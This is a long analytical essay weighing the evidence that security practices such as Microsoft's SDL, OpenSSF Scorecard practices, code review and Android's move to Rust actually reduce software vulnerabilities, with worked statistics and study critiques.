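To test whether a practice works, researchers have to compare software made with it to software made without it, and the comparison misleads if people looked harder for flaws in one group. Microsoft made the best-known attempt in the early 2000s, when it introduced a full program of security practices and then counted far fewer serious security bulletins for its next server system. Two later studies of open-source packages used the same scoring tool and got opposite results. Most experiments have tested a single habit or tool in a small exercise. The evidence is encouraging for some practices, but it doesn't show how much a full program lowers risk.

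### Microsoft's bulletin counts

Early in 2002 Microsoft trained whole product groups in security and had them focus for a time on modelling threats, reviewing code and testing it. It later extended this work to all of development, called it the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and required it for most of its software. According to Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Windows Server 2003 was the company's first operating system to go through most of the process. Its predecessor, Windows 2000, went through none of it.

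In an early blog post, Microsoft compared the two by their security bulletins, which announce fixes. For Windows, it counted only those rated critical or important. The post also covers two products whose teams did similar security work before releasing a service pack, a large bundle of fixes.

| Product | Bulletins without the security work | Bulletins with it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale |
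| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after the service pack |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after the service pack |

Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gives different totals for Windows, 62 and 24. Microsoft's paper describes its Windows figures as covering the year after each release, but that is hard to reconcile with the blog post, because Server 2003 would have needed 15 more bulletins in the last six weeks of its first year. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Patches for a Raft of Critical Vulnerabilities* (2004) reports only four bulletins on April 13, 2004, Microsoft's biggest patch day since it began monthly patching. The larger totals probably cover a longer period.

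The period matters because, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004), Microsoft began issuing bulletins that April that grouped fixes for shared files, and a single update covered 14 vulnerabilities. Any count that runs past that month makes Server 2003 look better than it was. The 320-day count is the safer comparison because it ended in March 2004. Michael Howard, who co-wrote the SDL paper, later told Microsoft's press office that Server 2003 had 63% fewer serious "vulnerabilities" in its first year, although the paper had counted bulletins.

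A fall from 40 to 9 is far too large to be due to chance, but the development process wasn't the only difference. Microsoft announced in *Windows Server 2003 Delivers Higher Level of Security Without Compromising Functionality* (2003) that it had shipped Server 2003 with more than 20 services switched off or running with reduced privileges. The web server was one of those switched off. Microsoft might still issue a bulletin for a flaw in such a service but rate it below "important", which would exclude it from the count. The SDL deserves some credit for these default settings, because its final review helped determine them.

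Microsoft also had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so its staff rated the old bulletins afterwards, when the company had an interest in the comparison. Nobody measured how hard outsiders searched each system for flaws. The real improvement was larger than the difference in the counts if more people were looking for Windows flaws by 2003, which seems likely, but smaller if they kept working on the older system because more customers ran it.

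The SQL Server and Exchange figures are weaker evidence because they compare the same product at two ages. Bugs found in the earlier period were no longer there to find in the later one, so some decline was likely even without the security work.

The web server in Server 2003 is a better example. Microsoft issued one bulletin for it in two years, for a component that customers had to install separately. This count didn't depend on severity ratings, and researchers could easily switch the server on to attack it.

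Microsoft's paper calls it "premature" to make conclusive claims, then concludes that its experience "indicates that the SDL is effective". The second statement is reasonable if it refers to the whole effort, but the figures can't show which parts helped because Microsoft changed so much at once. The blog post credits more than a dozen things, including training, threat modelling, code review, penetration testing and compiler improvements. Microsoft's central security team agreed that threat modelling was the most valuable part of the SDL, but the paper presents this as the team's opinion and notes that bug counts understate the value of work that prevents bugs.

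### Higher scores, more vulnerabilities

One company's history can't settle the question, so researchers turned to open-source projects, whose practices OpenSSF Scorecard can rate automatically. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) studied 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. They compared each package's scores with the number of vulnerabilities ever reported in it.

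Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability more for each extra point. The overall score explained only 4% of the variation in the counts, where 100% means predicting every package's count exactly and zero means doing no better than guessing the average. The team also built four models from the scores for individual practices. Three explained between 9% and 12%, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average.

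Popularity is a likely confounder. The average package in the sample had 72 million downloads and was used directly by 427 other packages. Popular packages attract people who look for bugs and enough contributors to review one another's code. Popularity therefore raises both the vulnerability count and the practice score, which can make a useful practice look harmful.

Invented figures for 200 packages show how this happens:

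| | High-scoring packages | Average vulnerabilities | Low-scoring packages | Average vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80 | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Obscure | 20 | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 3.0 |

Packages that score high on security practices have fewer vulnerabilities than low-scoring packages, both among popular packages and among obscure ones. High-scoring packages still have more vulnerabilities overall because most of them are popular, and popular packages tend to have more vulnerabilities.

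The study also left out any project whose good practices had kept it free of known vulnerabilities, because every package in it had at least one. Scorecard covered a project's last 90 days, while the vulnerabilities came from its whole history. If a project introduced code review because of a run of bugs, the data would link review with bugs. The public counts are also very incomplete. Zahan and colleagues point out that Elder's team found 1,047 vulnerabilities in the OpenMRS records system when the catalogue listed 11.

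The paper tells developers that four practices, including code review, will improve their packages' security, but its models don't support that advice. The models show which practices are most useful for predicting a package's vulnerability count, and a practice can be useful for that because packages that follow it tend to have more vulnerabilities.

### How matching works

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried again with 146,951 npm packages and a method called propensity score matching. It tries to recreate the comparison an experiment would have made, by pairing high-scoring packages with low-scoring ones that otherwise look alike. The procedure runs as follows:

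1. Divide the packages at the median Scorecard score into high and low scorers.
2. Estimate each package's chance of being a high scorer from characteristics other than its practices. Zahan and Williams used its downloads, age, size, number of contributions and number of direct dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. This chance is the propensity score. In the invented example it is 80% for popular packages and 20% for obscure ones.
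3. Pair each high scorer with the low scorer whose propensity score is closest, and discard any package without a close enough partner.
4. Check that the two groups now have similar downloads, ages and so on.
5. Compare the groups' outcomes. Zahan and Williams also weighted the packages to correct for any remaining imbalance.

Each package's weight is 1 divided by its chance of landing in the group it landed in. A popular package had a 20% chance of being a low scorer, so each popular low scorer counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times and each popular high scorer counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. With these weights, each group is half popular packages and half obscure ones, and the averages become 3.0 vulnerabilities for high scorers and 4.5 for low scorers. The estimated effect of a high score changes from 1.2 extra vulnerabilities to 1.5 fewer.

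Matching works only if packages with the same propensity score don't differ in some other way that matters. A careful engineer and a careless one may maintain packages with the same age, size and number of downloads. The careful engineer probably also sets up more of the practices that raise a package's Scorecard score. Zahan and Williams acknowledge that they couldn't match on expertise, resources or attitudes to security.

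### What the larger study found

The study had three outcomes: the number of unfixed vulnerabilities in a package and its dependencies, the time it took to update dependencies, and the time it took to replace dependencies with known vulnerabilities. A negative number means that packages with higher scores did better on that outcome.

| Outcome | Average for all packages | Regression coefficient | Matched effect |
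|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | 16.4 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Time to update dependencies | 634 days | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Time to replace vulnerable dependencies | 1,085 days | −0.1 | +74.7 |

Zahan and Williams interpret the coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point of score. But their regression uses a logarithmic scale, so each extra point multiplies the expected number of vulnerabilities by e^−1.4, or about 0.25. That would be a 75% fall, which is too large to believe as the effect of slightly better habits.

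The paper gives no units for the matched effects. The researchers converted vulnerability counts and update times to logarithms while preparing their data. If the matched effects are also logarithms, high scorers had roughly 85% fewer unfixed vulnerabilities and 40% shorter update times. If they are plain counts and days, high scorers had about two fewer vulnerabilities and updated half a day sooner, which is negligible compared with the average of 634 days.

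High scorers replaced vulnerable dependencies faster than low scorers in the regression, but more slowly in the matching. Only about 22,000 packages had data for this outcome. When the researchers split these packages into groups, high scorers were faster among larger, newer and busier projects and slower among small, old and quiet ones. They suggest that the practices are a burden for small projects. That may be right, but they looked for the pattern after getting a puzzling result, so someone should test it on new data.

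A more basic problem concerns the score itself. One of Scorecard's checks looks for unfixed vulnerabilities, the very thing the study counts as an outcome. Zahan and Williams left this check out when they studied 12 practices one at a time, but they never say that they removed it from the overall score. A project scores 10 on the check if it has no unfixed vulnerabilities and 0 if it has ten or more. Ten checks, with a total weight of 57.5, gave a result for nearly every package. For a project with results on only those ten, the difference is worth

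7.5 × 10 / 57.5 ≈ 1.3 points

of overall score. About 90% of the packages scored between 0 and 3.6, so 1.3 points could easily move one across the median. Part of the link between high scores and few vulnerabilities may therefore be the vulnerability count predicting itself. The researchers could find out how large that part is by recalculating the scores without the check. The 2022 study didn't have this problem, because none of its packages had an unfixed vulnerability and all of them would have passed.

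### Why the result reversed

Zahan and Williams attribute their different result to using a larger sample and accounting for project characteristics. Both probably helped, as did including packages with no known vulnerabilities. But the two studies also counted different things. The earlier study counted every vulnerability ever reported in a package's own code, and that number rises when many people look for vulnerabilities. The later study counted unfixed vulnerabilities, including those in dependencies. An active project can remove most of these by installing updates, while an abandoned project accumulates them as people find flaws in its old components.

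Good practices could therefore be associated with more vulnerabilities on one measure and fewer on the other, even in the same packages. A buyer would usually care more about unfixed vulnerabilities, but their number depends mostly on how well someone maintains the package, and much less on whether its programmers write secure code.

The results for single practices don't depend on the circular score. In the matched comparison, packages had fewer unfixed vulnerabilities if they were actively maintained, restricted changes to the main copy of the code, fixed the exact versions of their dependencies, or had a licence file. A licence file tells people how they may use the code and can't prevent a vulnerability. Careful maintainers are probably more likely to include one, which suggests that the matching didn't fully separate careful maintainers from careless ones. The maintainers' care may also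 explain some of the apparent benefit of the other three practices.

Code review was associated with more vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest that this is because reviewers detect problems others would miss, which is possible. However, packages with code review also took longer to update their dependencies, which better detection doesn't explain. Updates may have to wait for a reviewer. Also, if we treat fewer vulnerabilities as a sign that a practice prevents them and more as a sign that it detects them, no result could count against the practice.

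By contrast, Thompson's *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* linked review of proposed changes with fewer reported security bugs across thousands of open-source projects, according to a summary in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019).

### Experiments on writing and reviewing code

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same task. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner obtained nine versions of one web application, which different teams had written to the same specification. They searched all nine for vulnerabilities by hand and with the same automated attack tool. Frameworks, the ready-made code on which programmers build websites, affected how secure the applications were. Protections that programmers had to remember to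 apply kept causing problems. In the online shop, for example, one framework might always send typed text separately from the database command, while another only offers the option. Nine programs are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but the comparison is fairer than most because Finifter and Wagner searched them all in the same way.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, the same research group then hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and their results varied widely. Neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the variation may come from how willing they were to report a suspected vulnerability.

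A BSIMM scorecard wouldn't show such differences because it records only that a firm reviews its code, and a buyer couldn't detect them by asking how many years of experience the reviewers have. However, the experiment tested people working alone, and a firm can assign several reviewers to the same code.

In *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers prompted 124 freelance developers to adopt one of three identities before reviewing code. The prompts made no significant difference to the reviews.

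Experiments reviewed in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) also suggest that knowledge alone doesn't reliably lead developers to write secure code. In studies of password storage, developers who understood the security concepts still didn't always apply them, and years of Java experience made no significant difference. But an online study of 307 GitHub users found differences between more and less experienced programmers.

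Copying code helped in one of the password studies, but in a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, those who consulted the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. The quality of the copied code could explain both results. If so, a company might gain more from giving its developers a safe example to copy than from teaching them again why passwords need protection, but none of these studies compared the two.

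### A contest between builders and attackers

The most ambitious of the experiments was a series of three contests that Parker and colleagues ran in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams. Each team had about two weeks to write a program to a given specification, using any language and methods. One task was to write software for a cash machine and a bank that had to communicate safely while an attacker controlled the connection between them.

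Teams then spent about two weeks attacking one another's programs, with access to the source code. For each bug, they had to submit a test case, which software checked automatically. A security bug earned four times as many points as an ordinary one. The organizers showed the programs to each attacking team in a random order, so that no program would get most of the attention just for being listed first. This made the search effort much more even across programs than it is in public vulnerability counts, though it didn't guarantee equal effort.

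The choice of programming language had the clearest effect. Attackers found security bugs in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++, or 81%. Languages such as Java and Go check types of data before the program runs and also manage memory. In the paper's model, programs in these languages had 11 times lower odds of having a security bug, where the odds are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one. The odds for C and C++ programs were 17 to 4, or 4.25. Dividing by 11 gives about 0.39, which is a chance of about 28%. The paper reports this as 11 times less likely, but the chance is about a third as high. The estimate is very uncertain, with plausible values from about 2 to 50 times lower odds.

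Memory errors don't account for all of the insecure C and C++ programs. Only nine of the 17 had crash bugs, and none of the seven in the cash machine contest did. The teams also chose their own languages, so those that picked C may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

The contests offer some evidence about training too. Most contestants had just passed a series of online courses that included secure software and cryptography, and on average they had been programming for nearly ten years. Attackers still found a security bug in almost every cash machine program. The researchers considered whether teams from the course did better than other teams, but this factor wasn't useful enough to keep in their final model of security bugs. The comparison is weak because there were few other teams. Votipka studied entries to a secure-development contest in detail and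 found that developers struggled to understand and apply complex security concepts, a problem that a short course may not fix.

Of the 141 attacking teams, 34 said they used fuzzing or static analysis, and they had no clear advantage. Parker and colleagues think this is because those tools tend to find generic faults such as crashes, while the contest programs more often had design errors or misused cryptography. Teams found about one more security bug for each extra member, and teams that had successfully built a program found about four more than teams that hadn't.

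The organizers planned to count distinct bugs by seeing which reports a single fix resolved, but many teams never fixed anything. The organizers instead recorded only whether a program had at least one security bug, so a program with one counted the same as a program with ten.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better study would assign a full program of practices by lottery and then search every project equally hard. Suppose a foundation wants to pay for training, threat modelling, code review and automated checks at 60 open-source projects. It probably can't start with all of them at once, so it can draw lots for the order:

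| Group of 15 projects | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | waiting | program | program | program | program |
| B | waiting | waiting | program | program | program |
| C | waiting | waiting | waiting | program | program |
| D | waiting | waiting | waiting | waiting | program |

Every project eventually gets the money, which makes it easier to recruit volunteers. The lottery spreads popular projects and careful maintainers across the groups, along with other differences that nobody thought to record. Comparing projects at the same date also accounts for outside changes. If a much better AI bug finder appears in month 13, it affects both groups A and B, which have started, and groups C and D, which haven't. A simple before-and-after comparison like Microsoft's couldn't separate the effect of the new tool from the effect of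 the new practices.

Every six months, an outside team would take a frozen copy of each project and look for vulnerabilities only in the code added since the last copy, because older code would mostly reflect what the developers did before the trial. The team would use the same amount of time and computing power on each project, without knowing which ones had started the program. They would also need tools that the developers don't use, and planted bugs to check that they were equally good at finding bugs in every project.

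The count would exclude the developers' own bug reports, which avoids the problem the Dagstuhl group described. A trial like this would have been very expensive when people had to do much of the searching by hand, but AI tools that search code automatically have made it much more practical.

The trial has to be large enough to detect a realistic benefit. Suppose the searchers find an average of four new vulnerabilities per project in six months without the program and three with it. If the counts vary only by chance, a simple comparison with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

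8 × (4 + 3) / (4 − 3)² = 56

six-month observations on each side. The table provides 150 on each side. Real projects differ from one another by more than chance, and the first and last periods have nothing to compare with at the same date, so the spare observations would be useful. To detect a fall of 10%, from 4 to 3.6, the trial would need about 380 on each side, and 60 projects wouldn't be enough.

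Smaller trials can detect only large effects. *Security Incentivization* (2026) describes an experiment with 84 students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt. Eight teams earned rewards for reducing security issues, and six earned them for general code quality. Rewarding both groups was a good idea, because otherwise any difference might have come from the rewards instead of the attention to security. But by the same arithmetic, a trial with seven teams on each side, observed once, would have a good chance of detecting a fall only if it was about 60% or more.

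The researchers should publish their counting rules before the trial starts. They should also keep each project in its assigned group even if it ignores half the program, because a buyer needs to know what happens when developers adopt these practices and sometimes skip them. Finally, they should report how much code each project produced, since a program could halve the number of new vulnerabilities simply by halving the amount of new software.

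A second lottery could test threat modelling by giving half the projects in each group the whole program and the other half everything except threat modelling. This would properly test the Microsoft security team's opinion, but the foundation would need to recruit many more projects, because one part of the program probably has a smaller effect than the whole.

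## Memory-safe languages as a test of the practice view

The choice of programming language is one security practice whose effect has been large enough to see without random assignment. It made the clearest difference in the contests that Parker and colleagues ran, and Google has since measured the effect across millions of lines of Android, its phone operating system. A memory-safe language rules out a large class of errors in the use of computer memory. Its rules are public, so anyone with the source code can count how much of a program follows them, but not how much of it a training course improved.

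### Two memory errors and how Rust stops them

Suppose the online shop's program sets aside eight bytes of memory for an order code, and a customer types thirty characters. In C, a careless programmer can copy all thirty, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. If the next bytes record whether the customer is a member of staff, an attacker who types the right characters can gain staff access.

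The 20-year-old bug in Firefox was a use-after-free. A C program allocates memory when it needs it and frees it afterwards. A use-after-free occurs when the program keeps using the old address after freeing the memory, when other data may have taken the space.

C and C++ allow both errors because they omit automatic checks to give programmers speed and direct control of the hardware. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites Microsoft's estimate that memory errors caused about 70% of the CVEs in its products over a decade, and Google's estimate that they caused 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks.

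Java, Python and Go prevent these errors with checks and automatic clean-up while the program runs, but operating systems often need more control than that allows. Rust is a newer language that offers similar control to C and does much of the checking before the program ever runs. Its compiler rejects these four lines:

```
let mut orders = vec![1001, 1002];
let first = &orders[0];
orders.push(1003);
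println!("{}", first);
```

The first line makes a list of two orders, and the second stores a reference to the first order, its address in memory. The third adds an order. When a list outgrows its space, Rust moves it to a larger block and frees the old one, so the fourth line might print from freed memory. Firefox's bug arose in much the same way. Rust doesn't let a program change data in this way while it holds a reference that it will use again. Without the fourth line, the compiler accepts the program because nothing uses the reference after the change.

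Rust catches most overflows while the program is running. The length of a customer's input isn't known when the program is compiled, so the compiler adds a check wherever the program picks an item by its position. If no such item exists, the program stops. An attacker may still be able to crash the shop's program, but can't read or overwrite the neighbouring memory.

Some code can't follow these rules, for instance when it accesses hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers put such code in a block marked "unsafe", where they may use bare memory addresses and call functions that the compiler can't check. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks. The figure for publicly shared Rust packages was about 5% in a 2020 scan, which *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs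 for auditing Rust code* (Davidoff, 2026) describes as crude.

### The fall in Android's memory errors

Android's developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019. ThreatDown, citing Google's data, reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. These counts cover Android's security bulletins, which include serious vulnerabilities that outsiders report for rewards and others that Google finds itself. By 2024 the number was under 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025.

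The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors is a poor measure by itself, because a language could have very few vulnerabilities in total and still have mostly memory errors. *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem* (2023) sorted 360 vulnerabilities in Rust packages by type and found that 59.7% were memory errors. Comparing that with Microsoft's 70% doesn't show how much Rust helps, since neither percentage measures the number of vulnerabilities per million lines.

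For Android, the counts and shares together are more informative. The 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of all Android vulnerabilities, which implies about 70 of other kinds. In September 2024, Google projected 36 memory errors for that year, or 24% of the total, which implies about 114 of other kinds. On these figures, memory errors fell by more than 80% while other vulnerabilities rose by roughly 60%. If people had stopped looking for flaws in Android, both numbers should have fallen. The other vulnerabilities serve as a rough comparison group, which Microsoft's count of bulletins lacked.

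It is less clear how much of the fall is due to Rust. Most of the fall had happened by 2022, and Vander Stoep's figures show that Google's own developers added very little Rust to Android before 2023, while they were still adding a great deal of C++. New code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably accounts for some of the early fall. Google also worked to make its existing C and C++ code safer during those years.

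### Why changing only new code worked

Google left most of Android's old C and C++ in place. This can work because people gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code. In Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, the researchers estimated how long more than 5,000 vulnerabilities had lasted in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, like radioactive decay. If the average lifetime is L, the share of vulnerabilities that remain after a time t is

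e^(−t / L)

and half are gone after L × ln 2. The average was 1,501 days, which gives a half-life of 1,041 days, or a little under three years. It varied widely between projects, from an average of 758 days in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, to 3,169 in the network tool tcpdump.

For Android, Google used an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, so people find about a third of the remaining vulnerabilities each year. If a program has 300 memory errors, and each year people find 100 and new C code adds another 100, the total stays at 300. If the developers instead write all new code in Rust and it adds no memory errors, people find 100 in the first year, 67 in the second, 44 in the third, 30 in the fourth and 20 in the fifth, even though nobody has rewritten any of the old code.

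Because a real company can't switch to memory-safe languages overnight, Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. In the simulation, memory errors fell sharply towards the end even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because most of that code was old by then and people had already removed many of its faults.

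Android's count fell faster than this explanation predicts. If its developers had stopped adding memory errors completely in 2019, decay alone would have reduced the yearly count by 2024 to

223 × e^(−5 / 2.5) ≈ 30

Google projected 36, almost as low, although its developers kept adding C++ throughout. Google noticed that the real results were better than its simulation and suggested that its work on the older code might be the reason. Decay explains well why the old code didn't cancel out the gains, but it can't fully explain the fall.

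The half-life also covers only vulnerabilities that have been found, so old code may contain more than the curve suggests. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of vulnerabilities grew by about 43 days a year. They thought the more likely explanation was that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had instead been running out of new vulnerabilities to fix and working through the old ones, the shape of the curve should have changed, and it didn't. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, found that both programs became less vulnerable with age, although their developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code.

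AI search makes it riskier to leave old code alone. The half-life reflects how fast people found bugs when expert labour was scarce. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor warns that a new search technique can overturn any estimate based on past discovery rates. If attackers can search ten-year-old C code in an afternoon, its owner can't wait three years for half the bugs to surface. Android's developers were still fixing memory errors in December 2026. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists one in the software that decodes MPEG-2 video and another in the software that phone networks use for calls. Both could let an attacker run code, though Google had no reports that anyone had exploited them.

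### One near-miss in five million lines

Google has also compared the two kinds of code directly, and by November 2025 it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust in Android. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that handles images, and Google fixed it before any public release. An attacker couldn't have exploited it, because Android's memory allocator had placed inaccessible regions around the buffer, and the overflow crashed the program when it reached one.

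One vulnerability in five million lines is a density of 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical density for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million and describes the difference as more than a thousandfold. The ratio of the two figures is 5,000, but a count of one is too small to support that much precision.

The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events occur, shows how uncertain the count is. Suppose five million lines of such code would produce λ vulnerabilities on average. The chance of seeing no more than one is

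e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 5.6. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 0.03. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.03 to 5.6 vulnerabilities, or from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the upper end is some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

More faults soon appeared. In December 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025), a Linux kernel maintainer, announced the first CVE for the kernel's Rust code. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* explains that the fault was in Android's Binder driver, where two operations in unsafe code could collide, corrupt memory and crash the system. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64467* describes a later fault in the same driver that could release resources too early on 32-bit systems. If we count both as memory errors in Google's five million lines, the total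 is three and the upper end of the interval rises to 8.8, or about 1.8 per million lines, which is still some 570 times lower.

The interval accounts only for chance, and several other differences favor Rust. Most obviously, the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its vulnerabilities. The decay formula gives a rough correction. If all the Rust code were only one year old and its vulnerabilities surfaced as slowly as those Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, people would have found about 22% of them. The upper estimate would then rise from 1.1 to about 5 per million, still nearly 200 times lower than the C and C++ figure. If people had also searched the Rust code only a tenth as hard, the estimate would still be about 20 times lower. These corrections are probably too harsh, because the C and C++ figure also leaves out undiscovered vulnerabilities.

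That older figure is also somewhat doubtful. Vander Stoep doesn't show how Google calculated it, and at 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, a program of ten million lines would have 10,000, far more than Android's bulletins list in a year. The figure presumably covers many years, or includes faults that never reached a bulletin. If it were ten times too high, the first comparison would shrink from about 900 times to about 90, and the harshest from about 20 times to about two.

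The share of unsafe code provides a separate check that doesn't depend on anyone finding bugs. If safe Rust rules out memory errors and a line of unsafe Rust is as dangerous as a line of C, then a program with 4% unsafe code should have about 25 times fewer memory errors than a C program of the same size. At Google's vulnerability density for C, the roughly 200,000 unsafe lines in Android would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep's suggested explanation is that programmers review unsafe blocks more carefully and wrap them in small components that are easy to reason about. Some vulnerabilities may also remain undiscovered. A reader might therefore treat a 25-fold reduction as a cautious estimate and a thousand-fold reduction as plausible but unproven.

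The two languages also do different jobs in Android, but Google has not used Rust only for easy ones, which would have made it look better than it deserves. Google (2025) describes choosing Rust for a feature that reads data sent wirelessly from other devices, a task in which C programs have often had severe vulnerabilities. Differences between programmers are a smaller problem here than in the contests, where each team picked its own language, because many of Android's developers write both.

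The thousandfold figure applies only to memory errors. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) lists injection attacks, logic errors and some concurrency faults among the problems that Rust does not prevent. An online shop written entirely in Rust could still paste customers' text into its database commands and number its orders consecutively. Removing every memory error from Android in 2019 would have cut its total vulnerabilities by 76%, which is about a fourfold reduction. That is still a large benefit, particularly since Google finds memory errors more severe than most other kinds.

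### What AI bug-finders report in Rust and C

AI models have made it possible to search Rust code for memory errors much more thoroughly than before. Davidoff, who leads a working group on secure Rust code, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to look for these errors in widely used packages. The model had to write a test for each suspected fault and run it in miri, a tool that executes Rust code and reports any breach of the memory rules. If miri reported nothing, Davidoff discarded the finding.

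By June 2026 the audit had produced dozens of reports but no "truly devastating vulnerabilities". The most serious bug was a write outside the allowed memory in a decoder for JPEG XL images. It occurred only on 32-bit machines with very large images, and Davidoff's earlier fuzzing had missed it. The audit found nothing in the separate JPEG XL decoder that Firefox and Chromium were adopting.

Sergey Gordeychik (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, used AI agents to look for all kinds of faults and required them to demonstrate each one on the real code. By August they had 63 confirmed findings, including two in Chromium's image code and six in OpenAI's own coding tool. Some were errors in or near unsafe code. Others were crashes, inputs that made a program run extremely slowly, and ordinary logic errors.

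Searches of C and C++ have produced larger totals, including the roughly 1,000 flaws that the Arizona State team reported in the Linux kernel. But the searches differed in tools, effort and program size, so the totals can't be turned into a ratio. C programs also vary. In the scan that Stenberg described in May, Anthropic's Mythos found one vulnerability in curl, which had been carefully maintained for years. On the day Kroah-Hartman announced the first CVE for Rust in the kernel, the project issued 159 for its C code, but the meaning of that comparison depends on how much Rust the kernel had. In *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?* (2025), Kroah-Hartman guessed that there had been so few Rust CVEs because people had used so little Rust in the kernel.

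Google could make a much fairer comparison with Chromium, where it has replaced the old software for reading PNG images, web fonts and the common data format JSON with Rust versions that do the same jobs. Testers could give one AI tool equal time to search each old version and its replacement, and plant bugs in both to check that the tool searches the two languages equally well. That would control for the differences in components and search effort that make Android's figures hard to interpret.

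The findings so far suggest a difference in severity. The first Rust vulnerability in the kernel could crash a machine but apparently couldn't let an attacker take it over, which Kroah-Hartman called "a much better thing overall". A crash can still do harm, for example if an attacker repeatedly crashes a hospital's records system, but it doesn't expose the records.

Josh Aas of ISRG, which promotes memory-safe software, expects the move to Rust to continue even if AI can remove most of the bugs from C programs. One reason is that Aas expects bug reports to overwhelm some projects. AI models also work better in languages with stricter rules, and they can help with translating old code, which used to be a major expense. The number of bug reports seems the strongest reason, because Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors before anyone has to report them.

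### Why this practice could be measured

Researchers struggle to measure threat modelling partly because it has no obvious unit, and a team might do it well, badly or only on paper. Language choice is easier to measure. Each line is written in either Rust or C++, so Google could calculate vulnerabilities per line for each language. The compiler also applies its rules in the same way however busy the developers are and whether or not they are being audited.

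Rust's effect is also easier to measure because Rust prevents a specific kind of fault. Google's staff can label each vulnerability as a memory error or something else, and compare the two groups over time. Training might slightly reduce many kinds of fault at once, and nobody could tell from a vulnerability report whether a course would have prevented the fault.

The size of the effect matters most. Uneven searching could easily hide or create a 20% difference between two groups of projects, but it is much less likely to create a several-hundredfold difference. Most practices probably have modest effects, so measuring them would require the kind of controlled trial that wasn't needed for Android.

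Fuzzing is a useful contrast, since it also targets memory errors and many projects adopted it at about the same time. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzers, which spread from around 2016, to uncover many old vulnerabilities in Linux and then catch new ones quickly, so that average vulnerability lifetimes would rise and then drop. They saw neither change, and memory errors followed the same trend as other vulnerabilities. Fuzzing clearly finds bugs, so its effect on average lifetimes was most likely too small or too gradual to detect.

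Google could also measure how much effort the practice took, which the Dagstuhl group had complained that companies could rarely do. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Some of the difference may reflect easier tasks, and the figures leave out the time spent learning a new language, but a manager can still consider them alongside the security benefit.

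Other practices that rule out a whole class of fault, including designs that do this for AI agents, should be measurable in the same way. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database command was open to SQL injection. The team wrote one function that kept commands separate from customers' text, changed every command to use it, and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two and kept them from returning. Gaynor thinks the main purpose of searching finished code is to show where a developer needs rules like this, and that a team that fixes only the individual bugs wastes most of what it has learned.

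Supporters of practice-based assessment can reasonably claim Android as a success, but the evidence came from counting vulnerabilities. Google could show that Rust helped because it had spent years recording which vulnerabilities were memory errors. A company that records only how many bugs it fixes couldn't repeat the analysis.

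## Which evidence buyers, regulators and courts can use

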